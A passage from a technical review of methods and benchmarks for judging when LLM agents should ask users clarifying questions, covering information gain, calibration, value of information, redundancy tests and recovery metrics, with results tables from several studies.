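1. The model lists possible targets and discards those that contradict earlier answers. The method treats the rest as equally likely.
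2. The model proposes several multiple-choice questions.
3. For each question and each possible target, the model estimates the probability of each answer.
4. The method calculates the expected gain of each question and asks the one with the highest.

The calculation in the last step uses a rearranged formula:

expected gain = H(answers) − average H(answers, given the target)

This is mathematically equivalent to the earlier definition but easier to estimate, because a multiple-choice question has few answers, while there are too many possible targets to list. The second term also lowers the score of questions whose answers would be uncertain even if the target were known. Choudhury and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which the player already knows that the target is a man born in the 20th century. "Is this person European?" has an answer entropy of 0.97 bits, of which 0.17 would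 remain if the player knew who the person was, so the gain is 0.80. "Does this person prefer thrash metal over death metal?" has an answer entropy of 0.89 bits, but 0.88 would remain because knowing who the person was would hardly help to predict the answer, so the gain is only 0.01. Zhang and Choi's INTENT-SIM uses only the spread of the predicted answers, which corresponds to the first term, so it could rate a question like the one about metal almost as highly as the one about Europe.

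Choudhury and colleagues read the answer probabilities directly from the model where possible. Otherwise, a researcher can estimate them by having the model answer many times and counting how often each answer appears, which adds random error.

They tested the method with six models from 2024 on three sets of 100 targets. The table gives the success rate after 20 questions, averaged over all 18 combinations of model and set.

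| How the player chooses its question | Success |
|---|---|
| The model simply writes an informative question | 30% |
| The model picks from the candidate questions by its own judgement | 39% |
| Highest answer entropy (first term only) | 58% |
| Highest expected gain (both terms) | 71% |
| Highest expected gain, but using the model's unfiltered guesses about the target | 27% |

The last row shows how much the formula depends on the beliefs that go into it. The models were overconfident in a few targets and often proposed targets that earlier answers had ruled out. When those guesses weren't filtered out, calculating the expected gain worked slightly worse than not calculating anything.

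A poorly calibrated agent can misjudge how much a clarifying question will tell it. A model is well calibrated if the things it rates 70% likely are true about 70% of the time. Suppose a user is equally likely to mean the finance team or the product team, but an overconfident model gives finance 95%. It will estimate the expected gain from asking "Which team?" at 0.29 bits when the true figure is 1 bit, and may decide not to ask. An underconfident model overestimates the gain from asking about something that is already clear.

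Overconfidence distorts realised gain in the other direction. When the user answers "product", a well-calibrated agent's belief in that team doubles, a gain of 1 bit. The overconfident agent's belief rises from 5% to 100%, a gain of 4.3 bits. If researchers score each agent by its own beliefs, the agent that started out more wrong gets more credit for the same answer. They can avoid this by using the same separate model to estimate beliefs for every agent.

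### Rewarding an agent for information

In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) used realised gain to train a model to ask questions. They worked with τ-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which an agent uses tools to handle requests to a shop or an airline. A second, smaller model, the clarifier, reads the result of each tool call and either writes a question for the user or decides none is needed.

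In training, the researchers know the customer's true goal. They measure how probable the clarifier's model considers the text of that goal before and after the exchange, and reward the difference:

reward = (1/L) × [log P(goal, given the conversation, question and answer) − log P(goal, given the conversation)]

Here *L* is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the goal. The reward is the movement towards the truth from the earlier table, averaged over tokens. Not asking earns zero, and a question that makes the goal harder to predict earns less than zero. The simulated customer reveals details only if the question is specific and relevant, so that the clarifier can't collect rewards for vague questions.

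Deng and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter clarifier on 500 recorded retail runs and tested it on 115 new retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. Five agents averaged a success rate of 23.6% without a clarifier and 27.3% with the trained one, which asked 1.2 questions per task. A larger clarifier without this training asked 2.6 questions per task, and the average success rate with it was 23.0%.

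With an agent based on Qwen3-8B, training with the reward reduced the clarifier's questions from 4.2 to 1.3 per task, while success rose from 14.9% to 17.8%. When the reward was instead a judge model's assessment of the questions, success was 13.2%.

The evidence that it improved task results is weaker. The averages give the 50 airline tasks as much weight as the 115 retail tasks, and most of the improvement came from the airline tasks. If every task counted equally, the average gain across the five agents would be about 2.6 percentage points instead of 3.7. Missing information also explained few of the failures. The Qwen3-8B agent succeeded 15.4% of the time without a clarifier and only 18% of the time when it had the full goal from the start.

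When Deng and colleagues rewarded only the probability of the goal after the exchange, without subtracting the probability before it, success fell to 12.8%. This is puzzling because their training method compares several candidate questions for the same point in a conversation, and the subtracted probability is the same for all of them. By the published formulas, leaving it out shouldn't change which questions the training favours. The drop may be due to a difference in how this variant treated decisions not to ask, or to chance differences between training runs.

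If the model is poorly calibrated, the wording of the goal can distort this reward. The model assigns a probability to one exact text, so a reply that happens to use similar phrases can raise the reward without settling anything important. Averaging over tokens also gives little weight to decisive details. If a goal has 100 tokens and only one distinguishes the product team from finance, an answer that raises that token's probability from 50% to 100% adds only 0.01 bits per token.

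### Measuring new information by distance between texts

Ambig-SWE, a benchmark of code repairs, uses a measure that involves no probabilities at all. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Agents to Overcome Underspecificity in Software Engineering*, had a model shorten detailed reports of software faults and let agents question a simulated user who had the full report. To measure what an agent learned, they turned the shortened report and the agent's accumulated knowledge after the conversation into embeddings, and calculated

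new information = 1 − cosine similarity of the two embeddings

Llama 3.1 70B, which asked few, very general questions, scored lowest at 0.101. Qwen 3 Coder scored highest at 0.179 with an average of 6.0 questions per task, just ahead of Claude Sonnet 4 at 0.171 with 4.0 questions. A judge model that rated the user's answers from 1 to 5 also put Llama last, at 3.58, but gave each of the more capable models about 4, so the embedding scores separated the models more finely.

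This measure doesn't use the agent's beliefs, so it can't be miscalibrated in the usual sense, but it has a similar problem because the distance has no fixed relation to what the agent learned. A long reply about an irrelevant feature may move the embedding a long way, while replacing "finance" with "product" in an otherwise identical text may hardly move it. Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that the measure weights all information equally.

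The amount of information an agent obtains also doesn't predict success very well. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 obtained almost the same amount, 0.136 and 0.135, but Sonnet fixed 39.6% of the faults and Haiku 26.8%. Some of that difference must come from Sonnet being better at programming. Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that how a model uses information matters as much as how much it extracts.

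### Why bits are not usefulness

Even a perfect measure of how much information an answer provides wouldn't show whether that information matters. Suppose a user wants a report sent to the product team, but the agent doesn't know which of two versions to send or which of the team's two mailing lists, both with the same members, to use. If the options are equally likely, the answer to either question gives the agent 1 bit of information, but only the answer about the version can change what the team receives.

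To capture this difference, researchers score the agent's action instead of its beliefs. The value of a question is the improvement in the best result the agent can expect:

value = Σ P(answer) × (best expected result after that answer) − (best expected result without asking)

If sending the right version is worth 1 and sending the wrong one 0, an agent that doesn't ask has an expected value of 0.5. An answer about the version raises that to 1, so the question is worth 0.5, while a question about the mailing list is worth nothing because its answer leaves the expected value at 0.5. Decision theorists call this gain the expected value of perfect information when the answer makes the unknown fact certain.

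A question that gains fewer bits can also be worth much more. Suppose the agent is 95% sure that the user wants the full version. Sending it by mistake would reveal everyone's salary, a loss of 100, while wrongly sending the short version would only make the user ask again, a loss of 1. If the agent doesn't ask, it should send the short version, with an expected loss of 0.95. Asking would avoid that loss, although the question gains only 0.29 bits. Suppose the agent also has to choose between two equally likely file formats, with a loss of 0.2 if it chooses wrong. Asking about the format gains a full bit but avoids an expected loss of only 0.1.

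Rao and Daumé (2018), in *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, applied this idea to clarifying questions on technical help forums. In their example, someone asks for help with setting environment variables on the Ubuntu operating system. A question about the make of the wifi card would get a clear answer that is unlikely to help, whereas the version of Ubuntu probably matters. They rank possible questions by

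score = Σ P(answer) × U(post with that answer added)

where *U* is the usefulness of the expanded post. The formula omits the result without asking. This makes no difference to the ranking, since all the questions concern the same post, but it means the score can't show whether to ask anything at all.

*U* is hard to find. Rao and Daumé trained a neural network to recognise the questions and answers that had actually followed each post, so their *U* measures resemblance to what people asked, not whether the answer helped anyone. They also had pairs of experts choose from ten candidate questions for each of 500 posts. At least one of the two experts had called the method's top-ranked question the best in 27.7% of cases, compared with 25.2% for a similar network that didn't consider possible answers and 17.5% for a random choice. The experts agreed poorly on the single best question, with a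 kappa of 0.15, so human judgement is a weak standard for deciding which question is most valuable.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to estimate the value of asking a question while the agent is running. The model generates several things the user might want, predicts the user's reply to the question in each case, and scores the best response it could then give. The agent asks only if the expected score, minus a penalty for long messages, is higher than the score for acting at once. The paper compares this with two methods that use the same kind of beliefs but aim to reduce uncertainty. On ambiguous factual questions with GPT-5.4-mini, those methods gave answers of similar quality but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. Many of the extra questions apparently gained information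 that did not improve the agent's answer.

A question's usefulness in this sense also depends on what happens if the agent doesn't ask it. With Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' method, the agent asked fewer questions when users could correct its answer afterwards, because a wrong first attempt did little harm.

Counting only answers that change the agent's choice would be too narrow. *Receiver-Conditioned Clarification for Multi-Agent Food Assistance* (2026) points out that a decision can stay the same and still require missing evidence. For example, an agent may be right to send the short version but still need to know whether someone has checked its figures.

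### Facts that change the plan and facts that don't

All these estimates depend on a model's guesses about probabilities, usefulness or both. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, avoid this by using tasks for which a program can calculate the best decision. Their benchmark, Ask2Decide, has 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles, assigning nurses and blending sweets. The agent receives a short request and a set of records, and an operator knows facts about the day that are missing from the records. In the main experiment, the operator is simulated and calibrated on recorded conversations with people.

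In one task, the agent plans shared rides with two vehicles. The records say vehicle 1 has to be back at the depot by 11:40, but the operator knows that today it has to be back by 10:00. The operator answers only questions about specific objects, so the agent has to ask when vehicle 1 must return to learn the new time. It learns nothing by asking "Any other constraints?"

An optimisation program scores every plan with a loss from 0, for the best possible plan, to 1, for a plan that nobody could carry out. It then calculates how much harm ignorance of each hidden fact can do:

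regret = the smallest, over all plans, of max(loss if the fact does not hold, loss if it does)

The agent picks the safest plan it can without knowing the fact, and the regret is the loss it still risks. The calculation doesn't use probabilities. If one plan is best whatever the fact turns out to be, the regret is zero and the agent doesn't need to ask.

A fact can have zero regret even when it makes the result worse. In a task about blending sweets, the best possible profit is $2,800, but it would appear to be $3,250 with the outdated price of glucose syrup and $5,110 with the outdated price of maltose. The true syrup price has zero regret because it lowers the profit without changing the best blend, whereas the true maltose price changes the best blend and has a regret of 0.093.

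Whether a fact matters also depends on what else the agent knows. The earlier return of vehicle 1 has a regret of 0.353 for an agent that knows only the records, but 0.007 for one that knows all the other hidden facts. A 25-minute limit on each passenger's ride has a regret of zero for the first agent and 0.141 for the second. Tang and colleagues calculate both values and count a fact as relevant if either is above zero.

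The controls are called twins, which are facts of the same form as the relevant ones but with a regret of zero in both calculations. For example, the twin of vehicle 1's return time is that vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40, which doesn't change the best plan. An agent that asks about everything will learn relevant facts and twins at the same rate, while an agent that works out what its plan depends on should learn a larger share of the relevant facts than of the twins.

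The table shows the average share of each kind of fact that agents had learned before they submitted their first plan. The first pair of columns includes facts the operator volunteered, and the second pair counts only facts the agent had asked about.

| Tasks | Agent | Learned: relevant / twins | Asked about: relevant / twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 43 | GPT-6.1 Sol | 52% / 41% | 39% / 27% |
| All 43 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 39% / 32% | 36% / 31% |
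| All 43 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43% / 38% | 36% / 29% |
| All 43 | GLM-5.3 Flash | 3% / 0% | 2% / 0% |
| 17 large tasks | GPT-6.1 Sol | 37% / 39% | 24% / 21% |
| 17 large tasks | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 31% / 33% | 28% / 32% |
| 17 large tasks | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 26% / 27% | 15% / 17% |

Tang and colleagues report in their summary that agents uncovered 39–52% of the relevant facts and 32–41% of the twins. Those ranges cover three of the four agents and exclude GLM-5.3 Flash, which asked almost nothing. The three agents' rates were 5 to 11 percentage points higher for relevant facts than for twins, a small difference for 43 tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol's 95% intervals overlap considerably (42–63% for relevant facts and 30–53% for twins), but both rates come from the same tasks, so the difference between them may be more certain than the intervals suggest.

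The overall average also combines different results for small and large tasks. On the 17 large ones, which involve many flights, ships or clients, the agents learned slightly more of the twins than of the relevant facts. The published averages therefore imply a preference for relevant facts of very roughly 10 to 20 points on the smaller tasks. A lack of questions doesn't explain the difference, since GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per large task, more than on any group of smaller tasks, and still learned only 37% of the relevant facts. When there are few objects, an agent can probably see which ones its plan depends on, but with dozens of them it seems to choose its questions almost regardless of relevance.

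However, the twin rate probably overstates how many questions were pointless. An agent that asks when vehicle 2 has to return doesn't know that the answer will be 10:40. If a much earlier time would have changed the plan, the question was sensible even though this answer didn't matter. Tang and colleagues calculate regret from the operator's actual answer, so it resembles realised gain more than expected gain. To judge the question itself, they would have to run the solver for a range of plausible return times and weight each by its probability, which would require the estimates that the method was designed to avoid.

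## Whether the answer was already available, and whether the user could give it

An answer can change what an agent does even though the user didn't need to give it. If that morning's message says the quarterly report is for the product team, an agent that asks "Which team?" gains a full bit and sends the file to the right people, but it could have found the name itself. Such a question is redundant. There are four places where an agent might already have had what it needed:

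| Where the answer was | Example | Why the question was needless |
|---|---|---|
| The request | The user writes "send the short version to the product team", and the agent asks which team | The user has just said so |
| Files and tools | A message the agent can open names the product team | The agent could have looked |
| Earlier answers | The user answered "product" ten minutes ago, and the agent asks again | The user has to repeat the answer |
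| Ordinary defaults | The agent asks whether to attach the file or send a link, and the user is happy with either | The user would have accepted the agent's choice |

A user's earlier answers don't always apply to a new task. If the user said last quarter's report was for the product team, this quarter's may still be for finance. Defaults need a different check, because no file contains the answer. A question about a default is needless only if the user would have accepted a sensible agent's choice, and only the user's reaction can show that. The guessability score in LHAW (Pu and colleagues) gives its top value both to details with a universal default and to details stated elsewhere in the request, so it doesn't separate the two.

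### What needless questions look like

Stoisser and colleagues looked at what agents asked about when nothing was missing. They used the fully specified data-science tasks from Ambig-DS and the permissive prompt that led most agents to ask on most tasks. A judge model classified each question five times, and they kept the majority label. The table gives percentages of all tasks, including those on which the agent asked nothing.

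| Tasks | Agent | Asked nothing | Real gap | Style preference | Restated information | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Gemini 3 Flash | 12% | 2% | 14% | 6% | 67% |
| Target | GPT-5.4 Nano | 2% | 0% | 61% | 10% | 27% |
| Target | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 88% | 4% | 8% |
| Target | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49% | 6% | 10% | 2% | 33% |
| Target | GPT-5.4 | 35% | 0% | 51% | 8% | 6% |
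| Metric | Gemini 3 Flash | 5% | 3% | 3% | 3% | 85% |
| Metric | GPT-5.4 Nano | 21% | 0% | 41% | 17% | 21% |
| Metric | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 62% | 5% | 33% |
| Metric | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67% | 0% | 5% | 3% | 25% |
| Metric | GPT-5.4 | 13% | 0% | 62% | 0% | 25% |

A style question asks about the user's taste, and an out-of-scope question asks for something like modelling advice. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked a question on every target task, and 88% of its questions were about style. Gemini 3 Flash asked an out-of-scope question on 85% of the metric tasks. It asked nothing on 5% of them, so about 90% of its questions were out of scope, rather than the 85% that Stoisser and colleagues report.

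Agents asked for information they had already been given on at most 17% of tasks, and usually on far fewer, so more careful reading would remove only a small part of the over-asking. Most style questions would disappear if the agent used a reasonable default, and most out-of-scope questions would disappear if it knew what its user could be expected to answer. On both sets of tasks, the two Gemini models asked mainly out-of-scope questions and the other three asked mainly about style, so the kind of needless question seems to depend more on the model than on the task.

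Some of the out-of-scope questions may have been reasonable. On the metric tasks, the simulated user had instructions to refuse any question about whether the agent could use outside data or pre-trained models. Real clients often have rules about both. If the judge also treated these questions as out of scope, it counted reasonable questions as unnecessary.

Pu and colleagues also used a judge model. They used it to look for seven kinds of failure in trials where an agent asked at least one question. One trial can show several kinds. The table covers the four most relevant here. It also shows over-clarification among the trials that failed.

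| Agent | Trials with a question | Poorly put | Wrong target | Under-clarification | Over-clarification | Over-clarification, failed trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 132 | 45% | 35% | 31% | 8% | 16% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153 | 52% | 36% | 27% | 12% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 188 | 63% | 39% | 25% | 15% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 167 | 77% | 46% | 25% | 22% | 26% |
| GPT-5.2 | 280 | 97% | 47% | 21% | 38% | 46% |

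The high figures for poorly put questions come mainly from agents that combine several questions in one message, which ClarEval rewards. The three criteria for over-clarification are repeating a question or asking about something the user has already answered, asking about something the task states, and asking at least three questions for little improvement. Pu and colleagues use a separate criterion, under "wrong target", for questions the agent could have answered by exploring its files. The range of 8% to 38% for over-clarification therefore leaves out many questions that a quick search would have made unnecessary.

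Over-clarification was more common in failed trials for all five agents. This is weak evidence that needless questions cause failures, because the third criterion depends on how much the questions improved the result, so failed trials meet it more easily.

Agents had reliably filled in what was missing from LHAW's benign task versions, so these versions can be used to check whether questions were necessary without relying on a judge's opinion of each one. GPT-5.2 with its standard prompt asked in 58% of trials on benign office tasks and 74% on outcome-critical ones. When its prompt told it to write a plan before acting, it asked in 88% of the benign trials and 77% of the outcome-critical ones. There were only 15 benign office tasks, so the reversal may be due to chance. But planning didn't make the agent more selective, and may have given it more to ask about.

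### Testing whether the answer was available

A judge who only reads a question has to guess what the agent could have found out. A more direct method is to have a separate model try to answer the question without the user:

1. When the agent asks a question, save the request, the conversation so far, everything the agent has read, and a copy of the files and tools it can use. Leave out the user's reply and everything after it.
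2. Give the question and this saved context to a separate model, which may search the files but cannot contact the user.
3. Have the model either answer and identify the passage that supports its answer, or report that it cannot tell.
4. Repeat this several times, since a single search may miss something.
5. Compare the answers with the user's reply by meaning, not wording.

If the answers match and the passage supports them, the question was redundant. If the model can't determine the answer, the answer was unavailable, at least to that model. If the model confidently gives a different answer, the question was probably valuable, because the files would have misled the agent. In Ask2Decide's shared-ride task, for example, the records give an outdated return time for vehicle 1, so someone who only checked whether they contained a return time would wrongly call the question redundant.

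When the user replies "either is fine", researchers have no stated preference to compare with the choice the agent would have made without asking. They have to check instead whether the user would have accepted that choice.

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), two of whom also worked on Ambig-SWE, use a simpler version of this test to train CLARITI, a small model that writes clarifying questions about reports of software faults. A judge model, Qwen3 32B, tries to answer each question from the incomplete report alone and writes "I don't know" if it can't. In a second pass, it decides whether each question it answered was really redundant or was asking for more than the report gave. The score for a set of questions is

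non-redundancy = 1 − redundant questions / all questions

and a set in which more than half the questions are redundant earns nothing from the later parts of the reward. Without this step, the model learns to turn statements into questions. Told that a build fails with exit code 1, it asks what exit code the build returns.

This version covers only the first row of the table of sources. The judge has the fault report but not the code, so a question that the agent could answer by opening a file still passes. The judge also doesn't compare its answer with the user's, so an outdated statement in the report would count as a good answer.

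#### Lucky matches

A model that finds nothing may still guess correctly. If there are *m* equally plausible answers, and the model finds the answer for a share *k* of questions and guesses on the rest, it will match the user at a rate of

*a* = *k* + (1 − *k*) / *m*

which gives *k* = (*ma* − 1) / (*m* − 1). If the choice is always between two teams and the model matches the user 60% of the time, it really found the answer for only 20% of the questions.

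Stoisser and colleagues faced this problem when they checked whether their tasks were ambiguous. They had models guess which of two columns was the intended target, with no user to ask. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, reasoning from the data and general knowledge, were right on 57% of the 51 tasks (95% interval 43% to 70%), compared with 50% for random guessing. By the formula, 57% corresponds to finding the answer on 14% of the tasks, and the top of the interval corresponds to 40%. The result is consistent with there being no clues to the answer, but 51 tasks are too few to rule out that the models could infer it on a fair number of them.

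Requiring models to cite a passage that supports their answer helps, although they can cite one that doesn't. Researchers can also edit the evidence and run the test again. For example, if the morning's message names the product team, they can change it to name the legal team. The model's answer will change if it uses the message, but probably won't if it was guessing.

#### Stronger models and the cost of searching

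The result also depends on which model does the searching. Suppose a weak coding agent asks which version of a library a project uses, and a stronger model works it out from an old build log. The answer was in the environment, but the agent may have been unable to recognise it. Running the test with both the agent's own model and a stronger one distinguishes answers the agent could have found from those that only a stronger model could find. If both models find the answer, the agent should have looked. If only the stronger model does, the question was redundant in principle but sensible for this agent. If neither does, the question appears justified.

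Even an answer that the agent can find may not be worth finding. Reading one message takes seconds, whereas reading 4,000 may take longer than the user would need to type "product". Suppose a question costs the user *c*, a search costs *s*, and the search has a chance *q* of finding the answer. An agent that searches first, and asks only if it finds nothing, has an expected cost of *s* + (1 − *q*)*c*. An agent that asks at once has a cost of *c*. Searching first is therefore better when

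*s* < *qc*

If there is a 30% chance that the answer is in the files, a search is worthwhile when it is less than 30% as burdensome as interrupting the user. The separate model should therefore have a limited number of steps, and researchers should report the limit. Without a limit, the test will label some questions redundant even though a considerate colleague would have asked them. The formula also assumes that any answer the search finds is correct, so an agent has more reason to ask when acting on an outdated answer could do serious damage.

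### How looking leads to better questions

An agent that inspects its environment thoroughly will ask fewer redundant questions, but it may not ask fewer overall, because it may also notice gaps that it would otherwise have missed. In Elfeki and colleagues' experiment, Claude Opus 4.6's gap recall fell from 63% to 11% without the database and business definitions, or from about 2.5 resolved gaps per task to fewer than 0.5.

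A request to count "quick pit stops" looks complete to someone who assumes that the database defines "quick". An agent has good reason to ask for a time limit only after searching the definitions and not finding one. HiL-Bench's design depends on this process, which Elfeki and colleagues call progressive discovery. The agent starts work, finds a gap it can't resolve, asks about it, and carries on.

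The experiment covered only one model and one kind of task. Part of the drop may instead have occurred because HiL-Bench's simulated user rejects questions that are too general, and an agent that can't see the tables will find it hard to be specific. Claude may have suspected some gaps but been unable to name them precisely enough. In either case, the agent needed the database to ask a question that got an answer.

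Instructing an agent to ask all its questions at the start is therefore risky, even though it spares the user later interruptions. Pu and colleagues' judge flags a timing error if an agent asks three or more questions in the first tenth of a run without exploring between them. The judge found timing errors of any kind in at most 4% of the trials with questions, so current agents seem to do this rarely. Scoring an agent by how few questions it asks has a related flaw, since it would penalise an agent whose search turned up three real gaps.

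### Questions that the user cannot answer

A question about missing information is useless if the user doesn't know the answer, even when the agent can't find it anywhere in its environment. Vijayvargiya and colleagues studied this using 500 real fault reports from SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of code repairs. GPT-5 rewrote each report to leave out some information. GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 nano then wrote questions about the incomplete versions, and GPT-5 judged whether each version of the report contained the answers.

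They call a question answerable if only the complete report contains the answer, unanswerable if neither version does, and redundant if the incomplete version already does. A request such as "Can you provide more details?" counts as unanswerable because it doesn't ask for anything in particular. Training has to check for redundancy first, because the complete report also answers every redundant question. Otherwise, a model could get a perfect score for answerability by asking only about what it had just read.

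To find out how answerable and unanswerable questions differ, Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared the two groups on a large set of automatically generated characteristics and sorted the 60 most distinctive into four themes:

| What answerable questions do | Answerable | Unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for evidence the user can share | "Share the stack trace" | "What is the middleware execution order?" |
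| Ask for a precise value | "Which Python version?" | "What is the optimal version?" |
| Ask for the smallest useful piece | "Provide a 10-line script demonstrating this" | "Describe your entire architecture" |
| Ask for something the user can do or see | "Run pytest -v and share output" | "What would happen if you refactored?" |

A stack trace is the list of function calls that a program prints when it crashes. The user can copy it without understanding it, and the agent can use it to work out what happened inside the program. Agents in other fields could also ask for information the user can provide and work out the rest from it. For example, an office worker may not know which access group covers the product team's folder, but can easily name the people who should be able to open it.

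The themes are sensible, but the differences behind them are small, with a median effect size for each theme between 0.07 and 0.11, where zero means no difference. The summary describes all 60 characteristics as statistically significant, but nine are not marked as significant in the detailed results. The themes are better treated as advice on wording than as a way to predict whether a particular user can answer a particular question.

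#### Fewer questions, similar success

CLARITI is an 8-billion-parameter model that Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained to write better questions. Its reward gives equal weight to four criteria: the questions should not be redundant, should be specific to the report and different from each other, should be answerable, and should ask for the kinds of information that a separate analysis had linked to successful repairs. They tested the model on 250 incomplete reports. A simulated user answered each set of questions from the complete report, and the same coding agent then attempted every repair.

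| Who wrote the questions | Questions per report | Share answerable | Repairs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | – | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 nano | 5.2 | 34% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 37% | 35.6% |
| CLARITI trained without the answerability reward | 2.5 | 34% | 24.4% |
| CLARITI | 3.0 | 37% | 36.8% |
| Nobody, but the agent had the complete report | 0 | – | 41.6% |

CLARITI and GPT-5 were effectively tied on success, with a difference of only three repairs out of 250. But CLARITI asked 41% fewer questions, so the user faced about two fewer per report.

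The share of answerable questions was almost the same for both models, at about 1.1 of CLARITI's 3.0 questions and 1.9 of GPT-5's 5.1, so answerability doesn't explain why CLARITI needed fewer questions. The coding agent did equally well with fewer answers, probably because CLARITI chose its topics better. CLARITI used 26% of its questions to ask what exactly was going wrong, compared with 10% for GPT-5. It also sometimes asked nothing, as it did for one report where all of GPT-5 nano's questions were redundant and all of GPT-5's were unanswerable. Vijayvargiya and colleagues think this was probably a by-product of penalising bad questions, not a learned policy of asking nothing.

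Removing the answerability reward from training lowered the coding agent's success rate to 24.4%. Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that unanswerable questions harm the agent by filling its context with useless material. The results don't establish this, because 24.4% is slightly better than the agent did with no questions at all. GPT-5 nano asked twice as many questions, and they were no more answerable, yet the agent succeeded more often with them. The ablation shows that the reward mattered for training, but not that each unanswerable question does harm.

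In every condition, more than 60% of the questions were redundant or unanswerable. Real users might be able to answer more of them, because the test treats the complete report as everything the user knows. Someone who leaves the Python version out of a report can usually look it up in seconds, but the judge would call a question about it unanswerable. The test can also overestimate what users can answer, if they have forgotten a detail or no longer have the file. Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that real users may know more or less than the report contains. To find out how many of the questions people could answer, researchers would have to ask the people who filed the reports.

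## Whether the task went better because the agent asked

To find out whether asking improved an agent's work, researchers run the same agent on the same tasks under three conditions:

1. **Complete request:** The agent gets the original task with nothing missing.
2. **Incomplete request, no asking:** The agent gets the task with information removed and has to manage without it.
3. **Incomplete request, asking allowed:** The agent gets the same incomplete task and can put questions to a user.

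The first two scores show how much the agent lost because of the missing information. Recovery is the share of that loss it regains when it may ask:

recovery = (score with asking − incomplete score) / (complete score − incomplete score)

In Ambig-DS, a set of paired data-science tasks built by Stoisser and colleagues, GPT-5.4 scored 0.61 when the request named the column to predict, 0.32 when the request could have meant either of two columns, and 0.52 when the request was ambiguous but the agent could ask one question. Ambiguity lowered the score by 0.29, and the option to ask recovered 0.20 of that, or 69%. The table shows the same calculation for all five agents.

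| Hidden information | Agent | Complete | Incomplete | With asking | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 89% |
| Target | GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 60% |
| Target | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 83% |
| Target | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 73% |
| Target | GPT-5.4 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 69% |
| Metric | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 100% |
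| Metric | GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 83% |
| Metric | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 75% |
| Metric | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 100% |
| Metric | GPT-5.4 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 100% |

Recovery measures different things depending on whether the third condition requires the agent to ask. In Ambig-SWE, the benchmark of shortened fault reports, Vijayvargiya and colleagues required agents to ask because they otherwise asked almost nothing. The results therefore show how well agents use answers, but not whether they would have asked for them. Ambig-DS lets the agent decide whether to ask, so an agent that never asks would have a recovery of about zero, even if it would have used an answer well.

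Recovery is also easy to confuse with the share of full performance an agent reaches. The coding agent that worked with CLARITI, a small model trained to write questions, made 22.4% of repairs without questions, 36.8% with CLARITI's questions and 41.6% with the complete report. Vijayvargiya and colleagues describe this as recovering 88% of the fully specified performance, which is 36.8 / 41.6. By the formula above, recovery is (36.8 − 22.4) / (41.6 − 22.4), or 75%. Most of the 88% doesn't come from asking, because the agent reached 54% of full performance without questions.

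### Why recovery is unstable when little was lost

On the metric tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 0.04 and regained 0.03. The published figures have only two decimals, so the loss could be anywhere from 0.035 to 0.045 and the gain from 0.025 to 0.035, which puts the recovery between 56% and 100%. Rounding matters less for GPT-5.4 on the target tasks, where the loss was seven times as large and the recovery is between 66% and 72%.

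Chance variation between runs matters even more. The 95% interval for GPT-5.4's loss on the metric tasks runs from 0.02 to 0.06. If its true gain were 0.04, its recovery could be anywhere from 67% to 200%. Recovery is undefined when an agent lost nothing. Researchers should therefore report the three scores alongside recovery, and calculate it from averages over many tasks, because averaging the recovery of individual tasks would let a few tasks with tiny losses dominate the result.

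### What agents gained in LHAW

Pu and colleagues tested five agents on LHAW's 285 incomplete tasks, with and without a simulated user. Of these tasks, 100 come from MCP-Atlas, a benchmark in which agents call external tools, 85 from TheAgentCompany, which simulates a firm, and 100 from SWE-Bench Pro, on which only four of the agents were tested. The scores are pass@3. The last column is the share of trials with a question multiplied by the average number of questions in those trials.

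| Tasks | Agent | Complete | Incomplete | With asking | Trials with a question | Questions per trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% | 0.8 |
| MCP-Atlas | Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 63% | 0.7 |
| MCP-Atlas | GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% | 1.7 |
| MCP-Atlas | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% | 0.8 |
| MCP-Atlas | Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% | 0.5 |
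| TheAgentCompany | Claude Opus 4.5 | 62% | 32% | 39% | 48% | 0.6 |
| TheAgentCompany | Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | 32% | 37% | 18% | 0.2 |
| TheAgentCompany | GPT-5.2 | 62% | 34% | 40% | 87% | 1.6 |
| TheAgentCompany | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54% | 29% | 35% | 79% | 0.9 |
| TheAgentCompany | Gemini 3 Flash | 69% | 32% | 36% | 32% | 0.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 93% | 69% | 73% | 12% | 0.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | GPT-5.2 | 88% | 69% | 91% | 81% | 1.0 |
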